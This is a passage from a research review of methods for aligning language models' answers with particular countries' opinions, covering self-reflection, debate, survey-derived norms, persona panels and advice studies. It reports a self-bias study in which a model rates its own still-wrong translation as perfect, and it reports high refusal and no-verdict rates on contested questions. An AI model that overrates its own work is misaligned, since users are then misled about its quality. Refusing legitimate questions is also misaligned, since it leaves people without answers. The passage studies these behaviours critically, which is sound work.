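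Claims that self-reflection makes models more neutral go back to *Self-Reflection Makes Large Language Models Safer, Less Biased, and Ideologically Neutral* (Liu, AlDahoul and colleagues, 2024). Its abstract reports a "100% reduction" in partisan responses, with 87.7% of non-partisan ones preserved, but these figures measure something narrower than they appear to.

The researchers collected 600 short answers about American policy on subjects such as immigration, gun control and healthcare. Three small models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.2 3B, wrote 200 each. Half were partisan answers to prompts that asked for the model's own perspective. The rest were moderate answers to prompts that also told the model to consider both Democratic and Republican viewpoints. Two larger models labelled the answers, and the researchers kept only those that both models labelled the same way.

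In the reflection step, each model labeled its earlier answer with a single letter, "a" for partisan or "b" for moderate. The prompt allowed no explanation, and the models did not revise their answers. GPT-4o-mini correctly flagged 100% of the partisan answers and left alone 87.7% of the moderate ones. The "reduction" holds only if someone then removes or replaces every flagged answer.

Even this ability to flag depended on the wording of the prompt. The table gives GPT-4o-mini's results for the four versions.

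| What the prompt had the model assess | Partisan answers flagged | Moderate answers left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer was Democratic-aligned or Republican-aligned | 100% | 78.7% |
| Whether it was moderate | 1.0% | 99.7% |
| Whether it was Democratic-aligned, Republican-aligned or moderate | 100% | 87.7% |
| The probability of each label | 6.2% | 86.0% |

When the prompt mentioned only moderation, the model labeled nearly every answer moderate. The main result comes from the best of the four wordings. With that wording, Gemini flagged 44% of its partisan answers, and Llama did no better than chance overall. A cultural check could be just as sensitive to wording. "Is your answer suitable for Iraq?" and "Is your answer too Western for Iraq?" might produce opposite verdicts on the same rating.

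Liu and colleagues ran a control without reflection only in a separate experiment on offensive language. The models had to translate French sentences into English but decline the offensive ones. With the best wording in each case, GPT-4o-mini caught 75.8% of the offensive sentences when it reviewed its translation and 75.3% when the prompt told it to pay attention to safety from the start. But it let more harmless sentences through with the review (97.8%) than without it (82.9%). Gemini caught more offensive sentences without a review (44.5%) than with one (36.3%).

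The partisan experiment had no such control, but its data suggest that a sentence in the original prompt can produce balanced answers without any review. The same three models gave both the partisan and the moderate answers, and the prompts differed only in the instruction to consider both parties.

### Why a model may favour its own answer

A review can fail because the model that made the mistake is also the one checking for it. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, measured this problem, which they call self-bias. They had six models repeatedly score and revise their own work, keeping a revision only if the model gave it a higher score than the previous version. Self-bias is the average gap between the model's score and the true one:

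bias = (1/n) Σ (model's score − true score)

A positive value means that the model overrates its own output.

One task was translating into English from languages the models were weaker in, such as Yoruba and Igbo. Scores ran from −25, for a translation full of serious errors, to 0, for a perfect one. In one example, GPT-4 translated a Yoruba sentence about mice that had been cured of diabetes as saying that they had developed it. GPT-4 and a human rater both scored this first version −11. After two revisions, GPT-4 scored its translation 0, but the human score was still −11 because the revisions had changed the wording without correcting the error.

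A human rater scored 50 translations by each of three models before the first revision and after the tenth, and found no measurable improvement. Meanwhile, GPT-4's self-bias grew from 8.1 to 14.6 points and Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6. Xu and colleagues suggest that models favour text in their own style. They also found that revision improved fluency but did not necessarily fix what the prompt had told the model to fix. Self-bias was lower in larger models and in models that received accurate outside feedback.

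A cultural self-check can fail in the same way. A model that is wrong about Iraqi opinion would approve its own mistaken rating, and it might judge its revised written answer better suited to Iraq when it had changed only the tone.

Feedback from a different model avoids part of this problem, because another model may have different gaps in its knowledge. Ki and colleagues tested this on the etiquette stories with all 21 possible pairs of their seven models. The two models in each pair answered, criticised each other's answers and then decided again. Average individual accuracy rose by nearly five points, from about 67% to about 72%, compared with a gain of two points from self-review. But both models beat their self-review accuracy in only nine of the 21 pairs.

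If the two models still disagreed, a larger model, Gemma 2 27B, chose the final answer, which raised the average to 76.3%. But the larger model scored 79.2% when it answered the questions alone, so using it for the whole task would have worked better for most pairs. Letting each model choose between reflecting and debating did not help either, and gave an average of 75.6%.

### Inferring the culture back from the answer

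Most reviews begin with the answer and the target side by side, which makes it easy for the model to declare a match. Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *CALM*, built a check that works in reverse. CALM is a set of trained components added to an existing language model, in the main version Qwen3-32B. It works in four steps:

1. It forms an internal representation of the culture that the input calls for, using explicit signs such as idioms and honorifics as well as subtler ones such as formality.
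2. It uses this representation to write itself a short prompt, for example one about what is customary in a hierarchical society, and then produces an output.
3. A separate component estimates a cultural identity from that output.
4. If the similarity between the two representations falls below a set threshold, CALM revises the first one, writes a new prompt and answers again.

On the divorce question, this kind of check might estimate that a rating of 8 came from the Netherlands and send it back for revision if the target country was Iraq.

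The researchers measured what each part adds by removing it and testing the system on true-or-false statements about customs around the world. The full system had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 89.1. Removing steps 2 to 4 lowered the score to 85.3, and removing only the identity check lowered it to 86.7. The check added 2.4 points, a modest gain similar in size to the one from self-review on the etiquette stories. GPT-4 scored 93.1 without any of these steps.

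CALM is not evidence about prompts, because its components need training, which a user cannot do by typing instructions. Its other tests involved recognising hate speech, stereotypes and the values expressed in a text, and none measured a stance on a survey question. CALM's check also compares an output with the system's own representation of a culture, so an output that matches an inaccurate representation would pass.

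A prompt could imitate the reverse step by showing the model an answer without saying which country it was for, having it guess the country, and asking for a revision if the guess was wrong. This would make it harder for the model to approve its own work automatically. But it would work poorly for single ratings, since many countries have similar averages, and it might favor caricature, because exaggerated answers are the easiest to match to a country.

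### A debate that aims at neutrality

In *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate*, Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had one model play five characters, one each from Amsterdam, Guangzhou, Nairobi, Amman and Chennai, with a short biography and a list of values for each. All five answered the question, read the others' answers and revised their own, looking for common ground while keeping their differences. The model then merged the five revised answers into one.

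The test had 100 everyday questions in English and 100 in Chinese, on topics such as food, festivals and manners. AI judges decided whether each answer leaned toward a particular culture, and the no-bias rate is the share of answers that did not. The table gives GPT-4o's results in English, first averaged over eight judges, who disagreed widely, and then by majority vote among judges with different cultural personas.

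| Method | Average no-bias rate | No-bias rate by vote |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 47.6% | 69% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 40.8% | 69% |
| Ordinary debate | 39.5% | 59% |
| Cultural debate | 57.6% | 86% |

More deliberation alone did not reduce bias. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the average no-bias rate for all three models tested, in both languages. Ordinary debate, with participants who have no cultural identity, lowered it for GPT-4o in both languages but had mixed effects on the other two models. One possible explanation is that a model elaborating on a vague question fills in details from its default culture.

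The cultural parts of the debate made a clear difference. In a separate comparison with a single judge, the full method had a no-bias rate of 80%, compared with 59% without the biographies and 61% without the instruction to seek common ground. The no-bias rate was 53% after one round, 80% after two and 64% after three, so extra rounds of revision can undo earlier gains. However, Tan and colleagues ran each test only once, so chance could account for some of these differences.

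Cultural debate is meant to produce an answer that belongs to no particular culture, whereas a self-calibration prompt for cultural alignment is meant to produce one that fits a particular culture. An answer that perfectly matched Iraqi opinion on divorce would count as biased in this test. Merging perspectives also works better for some subjects than for others. A list of celebration dishes can include both Jordanian mansaf and Kenyan ugali, but a question about whether divorce is justifiable calls for a position, and a summary of five cultures' views may not provide one.

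## Having the model write or receive guidance before it answers

When models review an answer they have already given, they mostly keep it. Guidance comes before the first answer, so the model can use it in writing that answer.

How to interpret a gain depends on where the guidance came from. Notes the model writes itself can only bring out what it already knew, while survey results may teach it something new or just give it something to copy. For example, the norms supplied with the etiquette stories nearly stated the answer.

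### Notes the model writes for itself

Anthropological prompting is an early method of this kind, modelled on anthropological fieldwork. AlKhamissi, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*. The prompt begins with seven considerations, including the difference between insiders' and outsiders' views, the influence of income and class, and the principle that no culture is better than another. It then describes a person, such as a married 46-year-old man from Fayoum, Egypt, who has higher education and considers himself lower middle class. The model writes a paragraph of reasoning based on the considerations, then picks the answer this person would give to a survey question. Nothing in the considerations is specific to Egypt, so any facts about the country have to come from the model's training.

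The researchers tested the prompt in English on GPT-3.5, using 30 World Values Survey questions and 303 Egyptian respondents. They compared each simulated answer with the answer of the real respondent described to the model. To keep easy questions from inflating the scores, they paired each Egyptian with an American of the same age, sex, class, education and marital status, and left out any question that both had answered the same way. With the prompt, exact matches rose from 24.4% to 28.4%. A softer score, which gives partial credit for near misses on ordered scales, rose from 0.483 to 0.510.

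The ordinary prompt already contained the full description, including the country, so this gain comes on top of cultural prompting. The ordinary prompt also had the advantage of a majority vote over five responses, while the anthropological prompt had only one. But the experiment had no condition in which the model reasoned step by step without the seven considerations. Reasoning alone can change a model's answers, as it did when Kour and colleagues had GPT-4o write out its reasoning on contested questions. In a separate comparison, writing the ordinary prompt in Arabic helped GPT-3.5 about as much as the anthropological prompt did, raising exact matches from 23.4% to 28.6%. None of the 30 questions was about divorce, abortion or homosexuality.

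Another prompt has the model place the target culture among others. For Kenya, it tells the model to think about how Kenyan culture resembles those of Ukraine, Ethiopia and Nigeria, and how it differs from those of New Zealand, the Netherlands and Australia. Xu, Leng and colleagues (2025) tested this prompt in *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models*, alongside a larger method called CultureSPA, which trains a model on its own answers. CultureSPA has four steps:

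1. The model writes new survey questions, with World Values Survey questions as examples. Llama 3 8B produced 12,847 usable questions on 13 topics.
2. It answers each question once with no country named and once for each of 18 countries.
3. The researchers keep only the answers that changed when they named the country, which was about 27% of them.
4. They fine-tune the model on those answers, which changes its internal weights.

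They scored the model on 260 World Values Survey questions by comparing its choice r with the country's most common answer a:

score = 100 × (1 − √Σ(aᵢ − rᵢ)² / largest possible distance)

A score of 100 means every choice matches. Scores in the sixties correspond to a typical error of about a third of the scale, or three steps on a scale from 1 to 10. A gain of one point corresponds to roughly a tenth of a step. The formula squares the raw differences, so questions with ten options count much more than questions with four. The target can also be more extreme than the average. On divorce, the Dutch target would be 10, although the average Dutch rating is 8.2.

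| Llama 3 8B | Further training? | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No country named | No | 62.29 |
| Country named | No | 66.22 |
| Country named, with the comparison prompt | No | 67.50 |
| Country named | Yes | 67.29 |
| Country named | Yes, on answers written with the comparison prompt | 68.01 |

In the headline result, naming the country raises the score from 62.29 to 66.22, and training raises it further to 68.01. Naming the country therefore accounts for more than two-thirds of the total gain. The comparison prompt adds 1.28 points without any training, slightly more than the basic version of the training adds.

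The comparison prompt may give the model a hint about the results, as well as bring out what it knows, because its lists of similar cultures may be based on survey data. The lists are odd. Bolivia's, for example, consists of Zimbabwe, India and Ukraine. Such groupings look more like they came from survey statistics than from general knowledge, but Xu and colleagues do not explain how they chose them.

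CultureSPA assumes that when naming a country in the prompt changes the model's answer, the new answer reflects knowledge of that country, while an unchanged answer more likely reflects the model's default. To test this, the researchers trained the model on equal-sized samples of each kind. Training on unchanged answers improved alignment only for countries already close to the default, such as Canada and Britain, and reduced it for countries in Asia and Africa. A random mixture did better, and changed answers did best. Since the training answers came from the model itself, the result suggests that Llama 3 had some knowledge of these countries that naming them did not fully bring out, though the gain was only one or two points.

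### Survey answers as examples

Despite its name, *Self-Alignment* (Choenni and Shutova, 2025) gives the model survey results rather than having it check its own answers. The study used 237 statements based on World Values Survey questions, each with a blank and two words to choose from, such as whether religion is "important" or "unimportant" to the speaker. Before each test statement, the prompt showed five others completed with the majority answer from the target country. The prompt did not name the country, so the model had to infer the outlook from the examples.

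They tried choosing the five examples at random, from the same survey category, or by similarity of wording. Choosing the most similarly worded examples from the whole survey worked best. For instance, a statement about immigration and terrorism came after five about the effects of immigration on employment, crime, social conflict, cultural diversity and job vacancies.

The researchers collected ten responses to each statement without examples and ten with them. In English, with the United States as the target, Llama 3 8B gave at least one response that went against the American majority on 117 of the 237 statements. With the examples, agreement rose on 73% of these 117, fell on 18% and stayed the same on 9%.

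Some of that improvement would probably have happened without the examples. The test included only statements on which the model had already given a wrong response, and these tend to look better the second time. Suppose a model gives the minority answer 10% of the time, and its first ten responses include at least one such answer. By chance alone, the next ten would include fewer minority answers 53% of the time and more 18% of the time. The 73% figure also leaves out the other 120 statements, where agreement was perfect and could only have fallen.

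Chance does not fully explain the improvement. When Command R, a model from the Canadian company Cohere, went against the majority on a statement, it usually did so in nearly all ten responses, so chance alone was unlikely to change the result much. The examples still helped on 65% of those statements and hurt on only 8%. Similarly worded examples also helped more than random ones, although chance would have favoured both equally. The method also worked in other languages, improving 76% of Llama 3's misaligned answers in Romanian, with Romania as the target, and 72% of Command R's in Vietnamese.

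Choenni and Shutova compared the examples with a prompt that named no country, so their comparison doesn't show whether the examples add anything to cultural prompting. Xu and colleagues later tested this on Llama 3. Adding five answered questions to a prompt that named the country raised the average score from 66.22 to 67.33, but the effect varied widely by country.

| Target country | Country named | With five survey answers added |
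|---|---|---|
| Bolivia | 60.4 | 68.8 |
| Thailand | 67.1 | 74.3 |
| India | 63.1 | 69.3 |
| China | 65.5 | 71.0 |
| Nigeria | 60.5 | 58.6 |
| Australia | 69.5 | 64.3 |
| United States | 70.3 | 65.0 |

Results improved for 12 of the 18 countries and got worse for the other six. As with Jordan and Finland in Tao and colleagues' work, the gains were mainly for countries far from the model's default, though Nigeria is an exception. Examples given without the country's name worked so poorly that Xu and colleagues left that condition out of their main results.

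### Norms derived from a questionnaire

Five survey answers are narrow evidence about a culture, and a model may not see how they bear on a different question. Wang, Zhu and Sang, in *Reasoning Shapes Alignment*, a paper at the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, had the model first turn survey answers into general norms. Their method, Cultural Norm-based Cultural Alignment, is meant for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. They tested three small ones that had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, and compared three ways of deriving norms:

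- **Topic only:** The model receives a country and a topic, such as religious values in the United States, and writes norms from what it already knows.
- **Top answers:** The model also receives five survey questions on the topic, each with the country's most common answer. It writes one norm for each question and then summarises them in a more general norm.
- **Ranked answers:** The procedure is the same, but the model sees all the options for each question in order of popularity.

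The model then answers other survey questions in the role of someone from the country, with the norms for the relevant topic in its prompt. The table gives average scores for 18 countries, on the same measure Xu and colleagues used. Every prompt, including the one without guidance, names the country.

| Guidance | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.22 | 64.13 | 65.55 |
| Norms from the topic only | 61.19 | 64.77 | 66.40 |
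| Norms from top answers | 61.66 | 65.80 | 68.24 |
| Norms from ranked answers | 61.11 | 64.12 | 65.94 |
| Survey answers pasted in directly | 60.38 | 62.05 | 67.21 |

This experiment comes closest to separating recall from new information. For the 14B model, norms from its own knowledge added 0.85 points and norms based on survey answers added 2.69, so roughly a third of the gain required no outside facts. The 2.69-point gain is only about a quarter of a step on a ten-point scale. The smallest model gained nothing from its own norms and little from the survey-based ones.

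Norms from top answers beat pasted survey answers for all three models, by 1.0 to 3.8 points. A norm may be easier to apply to a new question than a handful of individual answers. Ranked answers contain more information than top answers, yet they helped less. Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra detail acts as noise. The scoring could also be partly responsible, because it counts only the most common answer, not how opinion divides. Ranked answers might do better on a measure that compared full distributions.

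The researchers conclude that stronger reasoners derive better norms and use them better. Their evidence comes from having the models exchange norms. The 7B model scored 63.21 with the 14B model's norms, compared with 61.66 with its own, while the 14B model still reached 67.23 with the 7B model's norms. But these models differ in size and family as well as in reasoning ability. The pattern is also uneven, since the 8B model gained less from the 14B model's norms (1.47 points) than the 7B model did (1.99).

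Comparing the reasoning models with ordinary models of the same family and size better isolates the effect of reasoning. With the same norms, the two reasoning models gained 1.47 and 2.69 points, and their ordinary counterparts gained 1.14 and 2.30. Reasoning seems to add a few tenths of a point to the gain. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an ordinary model, had the highest score in the comparison, 68.86.

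### A panel of simulated respondents

*Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) presents DISCA, short for Disagreement-Informed Steering for Cultural Alignment. DISCA represents a country with several simulated people, whereas a list of norms treats the country as if its people agreed. The researchers built four personas for each country from individual responses to the World Values Survey. Three represent younger, middle-aged and older people, and the fourth represents the country as a whole. Each persona is a prompt in the country's language.

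DISCA needs no training, but prompting alone isn't enough, because software has to read and adjust the model's numerical score for each answer option. The main test used crash dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people around the world chose whom a self-driving car should spare. Each dilemma isolates one factor, such as age, sex or the number of lives at stake. Moral preferences in these dilemmas differ between countries, but the dilemmas are not much like questions about divorce or religion.

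The difference between the scores of the two options shows how strongly the model leans toward one of them, with zero meaning no preference. DISCA adjusts this lean in four steps:

1. It records the model's lean without a persona and with each of the four. Suppose the default lean is 2.0 and the personas give 0.4, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.0.
2. The average of the personas, here 0.8, becomes the consensus anchor. In some cases DISCA blends it with the default.
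3. A cautious refinement searches near the anchor for a value that no persona strongly opposes. The search runs twice, and DISCA keeps less of the result the more the two runs differ.
4. A running country-level prior pulls the decision toward the average of DISCA's earlier decisions for the same country.

The caution in the third step has a statistical rationale. Assume that each persona's lean equals the population's true lean plus independent noise. The best fraction of the shift from default to consensus is then

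γ = Δ² / (Δ² + τ²/N)

where Δ is the distance between the default and the true lean, τ² is the variance of the noise and N is the number of personas. With Δ = 2, N = 4 and a variance of 4, the best fraction is 0.8. If the personas disagree more and the variance is 16, it falls to 0.5. DISCA cannot calculate this fraction, because nobody knows the true lean in advance, so it uses the agreement between the two searches as a rough guide.

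The researchers measured misalignment as the distance between the model's six average preferences and those of people in each country. Across 20 countries, DISCA reduced misalignment for all seven models, by 3% to 24%. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the score fell from 0.454 to 0.346. A written summary of the country's survey profile barely helped (0.452), while a prompt that had the model answer as six different personas achieved most of DISCA's improvement (0.364). The survey summary may have helped so little because it described general values that have little to do with car crashes, whereas the norms in the previous experiment matched the topic of each question.

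Dao-Sy and colleagues then switched off DISCA's parts one at a time. The panel and the country-level prior produced most of the gain. The panel's average alone reduced misalignment for five of the seven models, and with the prior added it did at least as well as the full system for six. The refinement, the most elaborate part, slightly increased average misalignment for all seven. In a separate test on two Qwen models, plain averaging with the same prior also slightly outperformed DISCA.

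The prior makes the method awkward to use on a questionnaire. It starts after 50 dilemmas and reaches a weight of 93% by the last of the 310, so the later decisions depend far more on the running average than on the dilemma itself. That average also pools all six factors. On a survey, the same step would pull an answer about divorce toward earlier answers about unrelated subjects.

### When the guidance and the test share a survey

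Guidance can reveal an answer without stating it. The World Values Survey has separate questions on belief in God, heaven and hell, and a model that has seen a country's answers to two of them can easily guess the third. Researchers call this leakage when it lets a model do well on a test without the ability the test is meant to measure.

The country averages that Rigouts Terryn and Bulté reported can be used to calculate how accurate plain copying would be. Iranians rate abortion at 2.7 and divorce at 3.7, so a model that saw the abortion rating and repeated it for divorce would be off by 1.0. The ten models in that study averaged 6.1 for divorce and were off by 2.4. Americans rate abortion at 5.1 and divorce at 6.6, so copying would be off by 1.5, compared with 0.4 for the models. Copying would therefore make the Iranian answer more accurate and the American one less accurate, with no understanding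 of either country. Adding survey answers to Llama 3's prompt had a similar effect, improving its accuracy for Thailand and China but reducing it for the United States. That does not prove that Llama 3 was copying, but copying would be hard to rule out with a test within a single survey.

Self-Alignment is the most exposed to this problem because its best version picks the examples whose wording is closest to the test statement, which is where copying is easiest. Choenni and Shutova shuffled the order of the examples and still found improvement on 73% of the statements, but this only shows that the order did not matter. When they had the model explain some of its answers, most of the explanations referred to the content of the examples, but in rare cases the reason given for agreeing was that agreement was also the answer to the earlier statements. A better control would present another country's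 answers under the target country's name. If the model followed them just as readily, its answers would be coming from the examples, regardless of what it knew about the country.

Wang and colleagues separated the questions used to derive norms from the test questions more carefully. They derived norms from 65 questions, five from each of the 13 topics, and tested the models on the rest, so both sets still covered the same topics. Their sample norm about American religious belief draws on answers about God, life after death, heaven and hell, which are also a good guide to how Americans would answer the other religion questions. Applying a norm to related questions is a legitimate use of guidance, but success there is weaker evidence than success on an unrelated topic.

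The researchers did run a test outside the survey that produced the norms, using a set of questions called CDEval, but only with a version of the model that they had fine-tuned on norm-based reasoning. Its average score across four countries rose from 58.90 to 60.52. A version fine-tuned on reasoning without norms scored 60.38, so the norms added almost nothing on this test. Nobody has shown that norms placed in the prompt help outside the original survey. The DSPy prompts have a similar limitation, since they were tuned and tested on the same ten questions.

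CultureSPA is less vulnerable because its training data contains no survey answers. The wording of the test questions could still have helped, since the model saw all 260 as examples when it wrote its training questions. Xu and colleagues repeated the process with only one survey question per topic as an example. The trained model scored 67.28, compared with 67.29 when all the questions were used, so familiarity with the test questions probably explains little of the gain. Anthropological prompting also supplies no survey answers, only the respondent's personal details.

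DISCA's main test avoids the problem because the personas come from the World Values Survey and the human preferences come from the Moral Machine. Its results on opinion surveys are more mixed. It brought a Qwen model closer to national opinion on GlobalOpinionQA, but that collection includes World Values Survey questions. On 560 questions from a Pew Research Center survey, DISCA ran without its country-level prior and beat the default answers, but a plain average of the personas did better still.

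Separate sources rule out copying, but they do not show that a gain comes from knowledge of the country. Dao-Sy and colleagues checked this by giving DISCA the profile of a random country, or of the one least like the target. For the 7B Qwen model, the wrong profile raised misalignment by no more than 0.003, while DISCA's total gain was at least 0.067, so a panel of the wrong nationality gave nearly all of the gain. Less extreme decisions score better on the measure, and averaging several personas tends to produce such decisions whatever country they represent. For the 14B model, the wrong profile raised misalignment by about 0.02, so this model made more use of the country's identity, although the increase was statistically clear only for the least similar country.

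## Whether the position changes or only the tone

Most of the gains reported so far come from tests in which the model picks a number or an option. But chatbots usually respond to people's problems with several paragraphs, so researchers must score the recommendation separately from its wording to tell whether the position changed or only the tone.

### Advice to users in twelve countries

Pourdavood did this with Claude Sonnet 4, using 55 World Values Survey items chosen mainly because their national averages differ widely. The items cover gender and family, religion, tolerance, political authority, economic values, and moral questions such as abortion and euthanasia. Pourdavood asked Claude each one five times as a survey question.

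Each item also became a request for advice. The item on homosexuality became a message from a father whose 19-year-old son has just come out as gay. The father's parents want him to tell the son that this is wrong, his wife wants to support the son, and he is torn. The item on army rule became a message from a citizen of a corrupt democracy who asks whether a military takeover is ever justified.

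Claude answered every request once with no country mentioned and once for each of 12 countries, giving 715 pieces of advice in total. The requests that mentioned a country began with "I'm writing to you from" and the country's name. The countries were Sweden, Germany, the United States, Australia, France, Spain, Japan, South Korea, India, Bangladesh, Nigeria and Egypt.

A separate instance of Claude Sonnet 4 then coded each piece of advice twice. For position, it estimated where the advice would fall on the scale of the original survey question. For rhetorical strategy, which is one aspect of tone, it chose one of five labels:

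- **Directive:** a clear recommendation for one position
- **Balanced with a lean:** several perspectives, with a preference for one
- **Pure balance:** equal weight to competing views
- **Deferral:** an explicit appeal to the user's own culture or values
- **Refusal:** no engagement with the dilemma

A human coder rated 40 of the responses, agreed with the model's label for 39, and differed from the model on position by an average of 0.175 scale points.

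The position hardly changed. Pourdavood measured how far each country's advice shifted from the advice given with no country specified, using Cohen's d, which divides an average difference by a standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 counts as a small effect. Ignoring direction, the shifts averaged 0.108 across the 12 countries. The largest was 0.174, for Bangladesh, and no country's overall shift was statistically significant.

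These averages could understate the change, because the survey's scales do not all run in the same direction. The permissive answer is 10 on whether homosexuality is justifiable, but 1 on whether homosexual couples make good parents. Unless Pourdavood reversed some scales before averaging, a consistent move toward traditional views would partly cancel out.

Counting individual changes avoids that problem. Survey data were available for 545 item-country pairs, and the coded position changed in 138 of them (25%). Of those changes, 83 (60%) moved toward the country's average and 55 moved away from it. Mentioning the location therefore brought the advice closer to local opinion in 15% of all pairs and took it further away in 10%.

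Even this slight tendency may not reflect any knowledge of the countries. Claude answered each request only once per condition, at a setting that allows random variation, so some codes would probably have differed if it had answered the same prompt twice. Advice that starts near the end of a scale also has more room to move inward, and nearly every country's average lies in that direction. A second round of advice with no country mentioned would have shown how many of the 138 changes were noise.

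The tone changed less than the paper's abstract implies. Pourdavood writes in the abstract that Claude adjusts its rhetorical framing to the user's cultural context, but in the results section describes the mix of labels as largely uniform across countries. Claude deferred to the user's culture or values in only 3.5% of responses, and it was not markedly more deferential to users in Egypt or Nigeria than to those in Sweden or Germany. The subject of the question made a much bigger difference than the user's country.

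| Subject | Deferral | Pure balance | Balanced with a lean | Directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral questions | 8.5% | 2.3% | 76.2% | 13.1% |
| Economic values | 5.4% | 3.1% | 82.3% | 9.2% |
| Religion | 3.8% | 9.2% | 69.2% | 17.7% |
| Political authority | 1.5% | 12.3% | 65.4% | 20.8% |
| Tolerance | 0.0% | 0.0% | 41.3% | 58.7% |
| Gender and family | 0.0% | 3.3% | 16.5% | 80.2% |

Five labels measure tone only coarsely, so Claude may have softened its wording in ways the coding missed. For example, a sympathetic sentence about how hard the situation must be in a traditional Egyptian family would not change the label. But on the measures Pourdavood used, neither the position nor the tone depended much on where the user was writing from.

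### How much the study can show

When Claude answered the items as survey questions, its answers fell outside the range of the 90 national averages on 31 of the 47 items with enough repeated answers. For example, it rated homosexuality 10, above the highest national average of 9.02, and army rule 1, below the lowest national average of 2.87.

Pourdavood calls this "beyond-human extremity", which is an overstatement. A national average can reach 10 only if every respondent chooses 10, but a single respondent can easily choose it, as nearly half of Dutch respondents did on divorce. Claude's survey answers resemble those of a consistently liberal person, and there are plenty of such people, even though no country's average matches their answers.

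The sentence about location was also a weak cue. An expatriate or a tourist could write from Cairo, and the sentence contained no instruction to apply Egyptian norms or check the answer against them. Pourdavood describes the result as a lower bound on how far Claude's advice can shift. This was not a test of a self-calibration prompt, or even of the usual kind of cultural prompting.

Using the same model to give and code the advice creates another problem. If Claude treats a concession to the family's wishes as mere politeness when giving advice, it may also code the concession that way, where an Egyptian reader might see a real change of position. Pourdavood acknowledges that the human coder shared the model's Western perspective, so the high agreement between the two coders does not rule this out.

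Pourdavood suspects that the fixed positions come from Claude's constitution, the written principles that Anthropic uses in training. Another possible source was the system prompt, which told Claude to choose the option that best represented its view. Removing it raised refusals from 14.9% to 44.4% of survey answers. On the 33 items that Claude answered with and without the prompt, the ratings were nearly the same (a correlation of 0.98), although its rating of prostitution rose from 5 to 7. The instruction therefore did not create most of the positions, but the study can't separate the constitution's effect from those of the original training text and human feedback. Pourdavood tested no other company's models. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, gave very similar answers (a correlation of 0.96), but it probably shares all three influences.

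### Speaking for a country and advising someone in it

These near-zero effects seem to conflict with the large shifts that Tao and colleagues got from GPT models by naming a country in the prompt. But those prompts asked the models to role-play, whereas Pourdavood's users wanted advice, and what most people in a country think does not settle what a parent there should do.

Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Advising or Convincing?* They gave six models 220 contested questions on public policy, moral dilemmas, etiquette, software choices and trust in AI, and made each model choose a side. Then, in fresh conversations, the model either argued for an assigned side or helped a user who already leaned one way. Some of these users were discussing a hypothetical case, and others were facing the decision themselves.

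Two judge models scored each reply from −4 to +4, with positive scores for replies that favoured the side the model had chosen. Let s₁ be the score when the user or the request favours that side, and s₂ the score when they favour the other. Then

influence of the model's own side = (s₁ + s₂) / 2

influence of the request = (s₁ − s₂) / 2

Suppose a model, making its own choice, favors divorce for an unhappy couple. It scores 3 when advising someone who leans toward divorce and 1 when advising someone who leans toward staying. The model's own choice has an influence of 2, and the user's leaning has an influence of 1. A model that argued at full strength for whatever the user preferred would score 0 and 4.

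When the models had an assigned side to argue, the user's request had an average influence of 3.87 out of 4, and the models' own side had almost none. All six followed the user less when discussing a hypothetical case. With a real decision, the user's influence fell by another half point on average, while the influence of the model's own side stayed about the same. A model can therefore present a view very well on request without that view shaping its advice. That would explain how naming Jordan could greatly change a model's survey answers while a letter from Jordan did not change its advice.

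The six models also differed widely. On public policy, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Ministral 14B mostly followed the user's leaning, while Grok 4.6 tended to argue for its own. Claude Sonnet 5 and Meta's Muse Glimmer reached no verdict in about 88% of their replies, though for different reasons. When forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Claude on 4%. Pourdavood's result for one older Claude model is therefore a poor guide to how other models behave.

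Pradhan and colleagues had users state an opinion, which is a stronger cue than a location, and used only one English template for each type of request. Still, every model promoted its own view more than four times as strongly on moral dilemmas as on public policy, so tests of political neutrality may miss much of the problem in personal advice.

Some of the contrast with GPT may be specific to Claude. In the six-country test by Luther and Brown, Claude Opus 4 was one of three models that did not strongly match any country, whether or not the prompt named a country.

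### Separating the country from the language

A similar sentence did seem to shift advice in a study of personal dilemmas by Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* The ten dilemmas included an arranged marriage, a husband who expects his wife to give up her career, and an eldest child with a job offer abroad. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered them in four versions:

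- in English, with no country mentioned
- in the main language of the user's country, with no country mentioned
- in that language, with a sentence such as "I am from India"
- in English, with the same sentence

Two judge models rated every answer from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). For all three models, the English version with a country scored as more collectivist than the plain English version. Cohen's d was −1.21 for Gemini, −0.61 for GPT-5.4 and −0.55 for Claude, several times larger than any effect Pourdavood found.

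However, the baseline for this comparison is weak. It has ten answers per model, and the interval for Claude, −1.35 to 0.13, includes zero. The judges' instructions also named the user's country, and a judge might well rate the same advice differently for an Indian and an American.

Comparing the two versions in the local language is more reliable, since they differ only in the sentence about the country. Stating a nationality can evidently affect advice, but the effect varies by language. Adding the sentence lowered the average rating from 3.95 to 3.50 in Chinese, from 4.05 to 3.52 in Spanish and from 3.15 to 2.93 in Hindi. It made almost no difference in Russian (4.02 and 4.00) and raised the rating from 4.10 to 4.27 in Portuguese.

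When the prompt mentioned the country, using the local language instead of English made Claude's advice slightly more collectivist (by 0.14 points) and Gemini's slightly more individualist (also by 0.14). GPT-5.4's advice did not change significantly.

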